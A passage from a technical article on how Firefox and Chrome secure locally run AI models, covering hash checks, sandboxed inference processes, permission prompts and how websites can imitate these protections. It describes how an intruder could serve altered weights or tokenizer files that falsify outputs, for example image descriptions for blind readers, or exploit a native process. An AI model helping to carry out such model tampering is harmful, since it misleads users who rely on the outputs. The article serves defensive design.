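An intruder on Mozilla's model hub could therefore serve altered weights or an altered `tokenizer.json` to everyone who downloads a model for the first time. In the PDF feature, these files could produce false image descriptions for blind readers, who can't easily check them against the images.

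Firefox's translation feature, which is older, has better protection. Its models are only about 10 to 20 MB each, and Mozilla stores them in Remote Settings along with the runtime, according to Ziadé's slides, *Firefox AI Runtime*. Before the feature's release, the developers discussed whether to check the hashes every time. Mozilla's *Consider how hash verification should work for language models and wasm binaries* notes that checking takes time, but that somebody could tamper with files in the user's folder. The developers decided to always check.

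Mozilla could do the same for its other models by adding a hash for each file to the signed record. Browser extensions may complicate this, because Mozilla wanted extension developers to be able to use the runtime too, and those developers may choose models for which Mozilla has no record. Mozilla could still require hashes for the models that Firefox's own features use.

### Speech recognition in a native process

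Mozilla has been replacing some of its WebAssembly code with native code, which runs directly on the computer's processor or graphics chip. Mozilla's *Speeding up Firefox Local AI Runtime* describes replacing ONNX Runtime Web with the C++ version to make inference faster.

A newer process called HWInference runs native code and no JavaScript. It uses llama.cpp to generate text and parakeet.cpp to recognise speech, and Mozilla's *HWInference* says ONNX Runtime should follow. Web pages can reach the speech recogniser through the Web Speech API, a standard browser feature, so Mozilla had to decide how much a page may control.

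Firefox displays web pages in what it calls content processes. An attacker who exploits a browser flaw from a page may take over one of these, and the design of HWInference allows for that. Suppose a page wants to recognise French:

1. The page requests the language `fr`. It can't name a model, a file or an address.
2. HWInference looks up `fr` in a table compiled into Firefox and finds a model ID.
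3. Firefox's main process looks up the ID in the same table and gets the model's name, revision and filename. An unknown ID ends the request here.
4. The main process confirms that the window making the request belongs to the content process that sent it. This stops a hijacked process from showing a prompt on somebody else's tab.
5. If the model isn't already on the computer, Firefox asks the user for permission.
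6. If the user agrees, the main process downloads the model.

A hijacked content process can therefore request only models in the table, and it can't give itself permission to download one. The table changes only with a new version of Firefox, so an intruder in Remote Settings can't alter it, but Mozilla also needs a browser update to replace a faulty speech model. The table lists a revision and a filename, but Mozilla doesn't mention a hash in its description, so someone who controlled the model hub could still swap the file.

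Firefox starts separate HWInference processes for web pages and for its own features. The process for Firefox's features may hold text from many sites, and web pages have no connection to it.

### WebAssembly's isolation against native speed

Mozilla compiles llama.cpp as native code in Firefox, so there is no separate binary for a CDN to swap. It also keeps its own copy of parakeet.cpp, fixed to one commit. According to its list of changes to that copy, Mozilla removed an audio-file reader that Firefox doesn't need, which leaves less code for an attacker to exploit.

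Running llama.cpp as native code gives up WebAssembly's memory isolation. If a malformed model file makes llama.cpp write past the end of a block of memory, as in the 2024 flaw, the WebAssembly version confines the damage to the module's own memory. In native code, the same mistake could let the attacker run any instructions in the HWInference process.

The operating system's sandbox then has to contain the attack. Mozilla's sandbox for HWInference resembles the one for Firefox's graphics process but has fewer permissions, with no access to the display server or fonts. The main process passes HWInference an open model file, so HWInference doesn't need permission to search the disk. An attacker would probably need a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer, but they could read whatever the process was working on, such as a user's speech or, in the process for Firefox's own features, text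 from web pages.

Firefox's WebAssembly runtime is protected by both the WebAssembly sandbox and the restricted process it runs in. Native code runs faster but has only the restricted process. This is a reasonable tradeoff for code that Mozilla reviews and ships itself, but it makes the missing hashes more important, because a poisoned model that could only falsify results in WebAssembly might take over a native process.

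### Chrome's built-in model

Chrome has a built-in language model, Gemini Nano, which web pages can use for tasks such as summarising text. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the model usually starts downloading when a page first calls a function such as `Summarizer.create()`. Chrome tests the computer's graphics performance to choose between a larger and a smaller version of the model.

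Google appears to protect these weights better than Mozilla protects its hub models. Code from Chromium (2024), the open-source project behind Chrome, connects the model to Chrome's component updater, which delivers parts of the browser between releases. Chromium's *Component Updater* explains that every component comes as a signed archive and that its installation code needs the hash of the signing key. The signature covers the archive's full contents, so Chrome should reject the download if anyone changes a byte of the weights.

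A site that uses Gemini Nano doesn't have to deliver a runtime, weights or tokenizer file, but it can't choose the model version. Chrome checks for updates when it starts and can replace the model while pages are using it. The site can't use JavaScript to check which version is installed. A prompt that the site's owner tested on Monday could give different answers on Tuesday, and the owner couldn't go back to the earlier version.

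Chrome's documentation does not describe a permission prompt like the one Firefox shows for speech models. Google told Android Authority in 2026 that in February it had begun adding a setting to turn off and remove the model.

Chrome also runs its model in a separate process. Chromium's *process sandboxes by platform*, last updated for version 128 in 2024, lists this process as unsandboxed on Android and most Linux systems. Google may have changed this since.

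### What a website can copy

The owner of a site that runs its own models can adopt much of Mozilla's design:

| In Firefox | On a website |
|---|---|
| The loader script comes with the browser | Serve the loader from the site's own server |
| Firefox checks the WASM binary's hash on every load | Use `integrity` for downloads and a custom cache that checks stored files |
| A second person approves new hashes and revisions | Require a review before anyone can merge a change to the manifest |
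| A list restricts the sources of models | Refuse any address without a known hash in `env.fetch` |
| A compiled table turns a language into a model | Keep model names in the site's code and never accept one from a link or a visitor |

Firefox's list approves whole accounts, while the `env.fetch` function described earlier is stricter and approves individual files. A site that uses the function for every model file has a check that Firefox lacked in March 2026.

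A site can partly imitate the separate process with an iframe, a page embedded in another page. If the iframe comes from a different domain, its scripts can't read the main page. The main page sends the iframe only the text the model needs and gets back the result. A hijacked copy of Transformers.js in the iframe could still read that text and falsify the result, but it couldn't read a password typed on the main page. A Content Security Policy for the iframe can also limit where the iframe sends data.

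A site could also sign its manifest, which would let it approve a new model without a new release. An intruder on the server that delivers the page could remove the signature check, as with any other check in the page, so signing helps only if the manifest is on a different server.

Firefox doesn't have that problem, because its checking code and trusted root are already on the user's computer when the files arrive. Only a browser maker can put them there. Only a browser maker can also provide native code in an operating-system sandbox, or a permission prompt that the page can't bypass. A website can ask the user before it downloads a large model, but a poisoned script on the page could start the download without asking.
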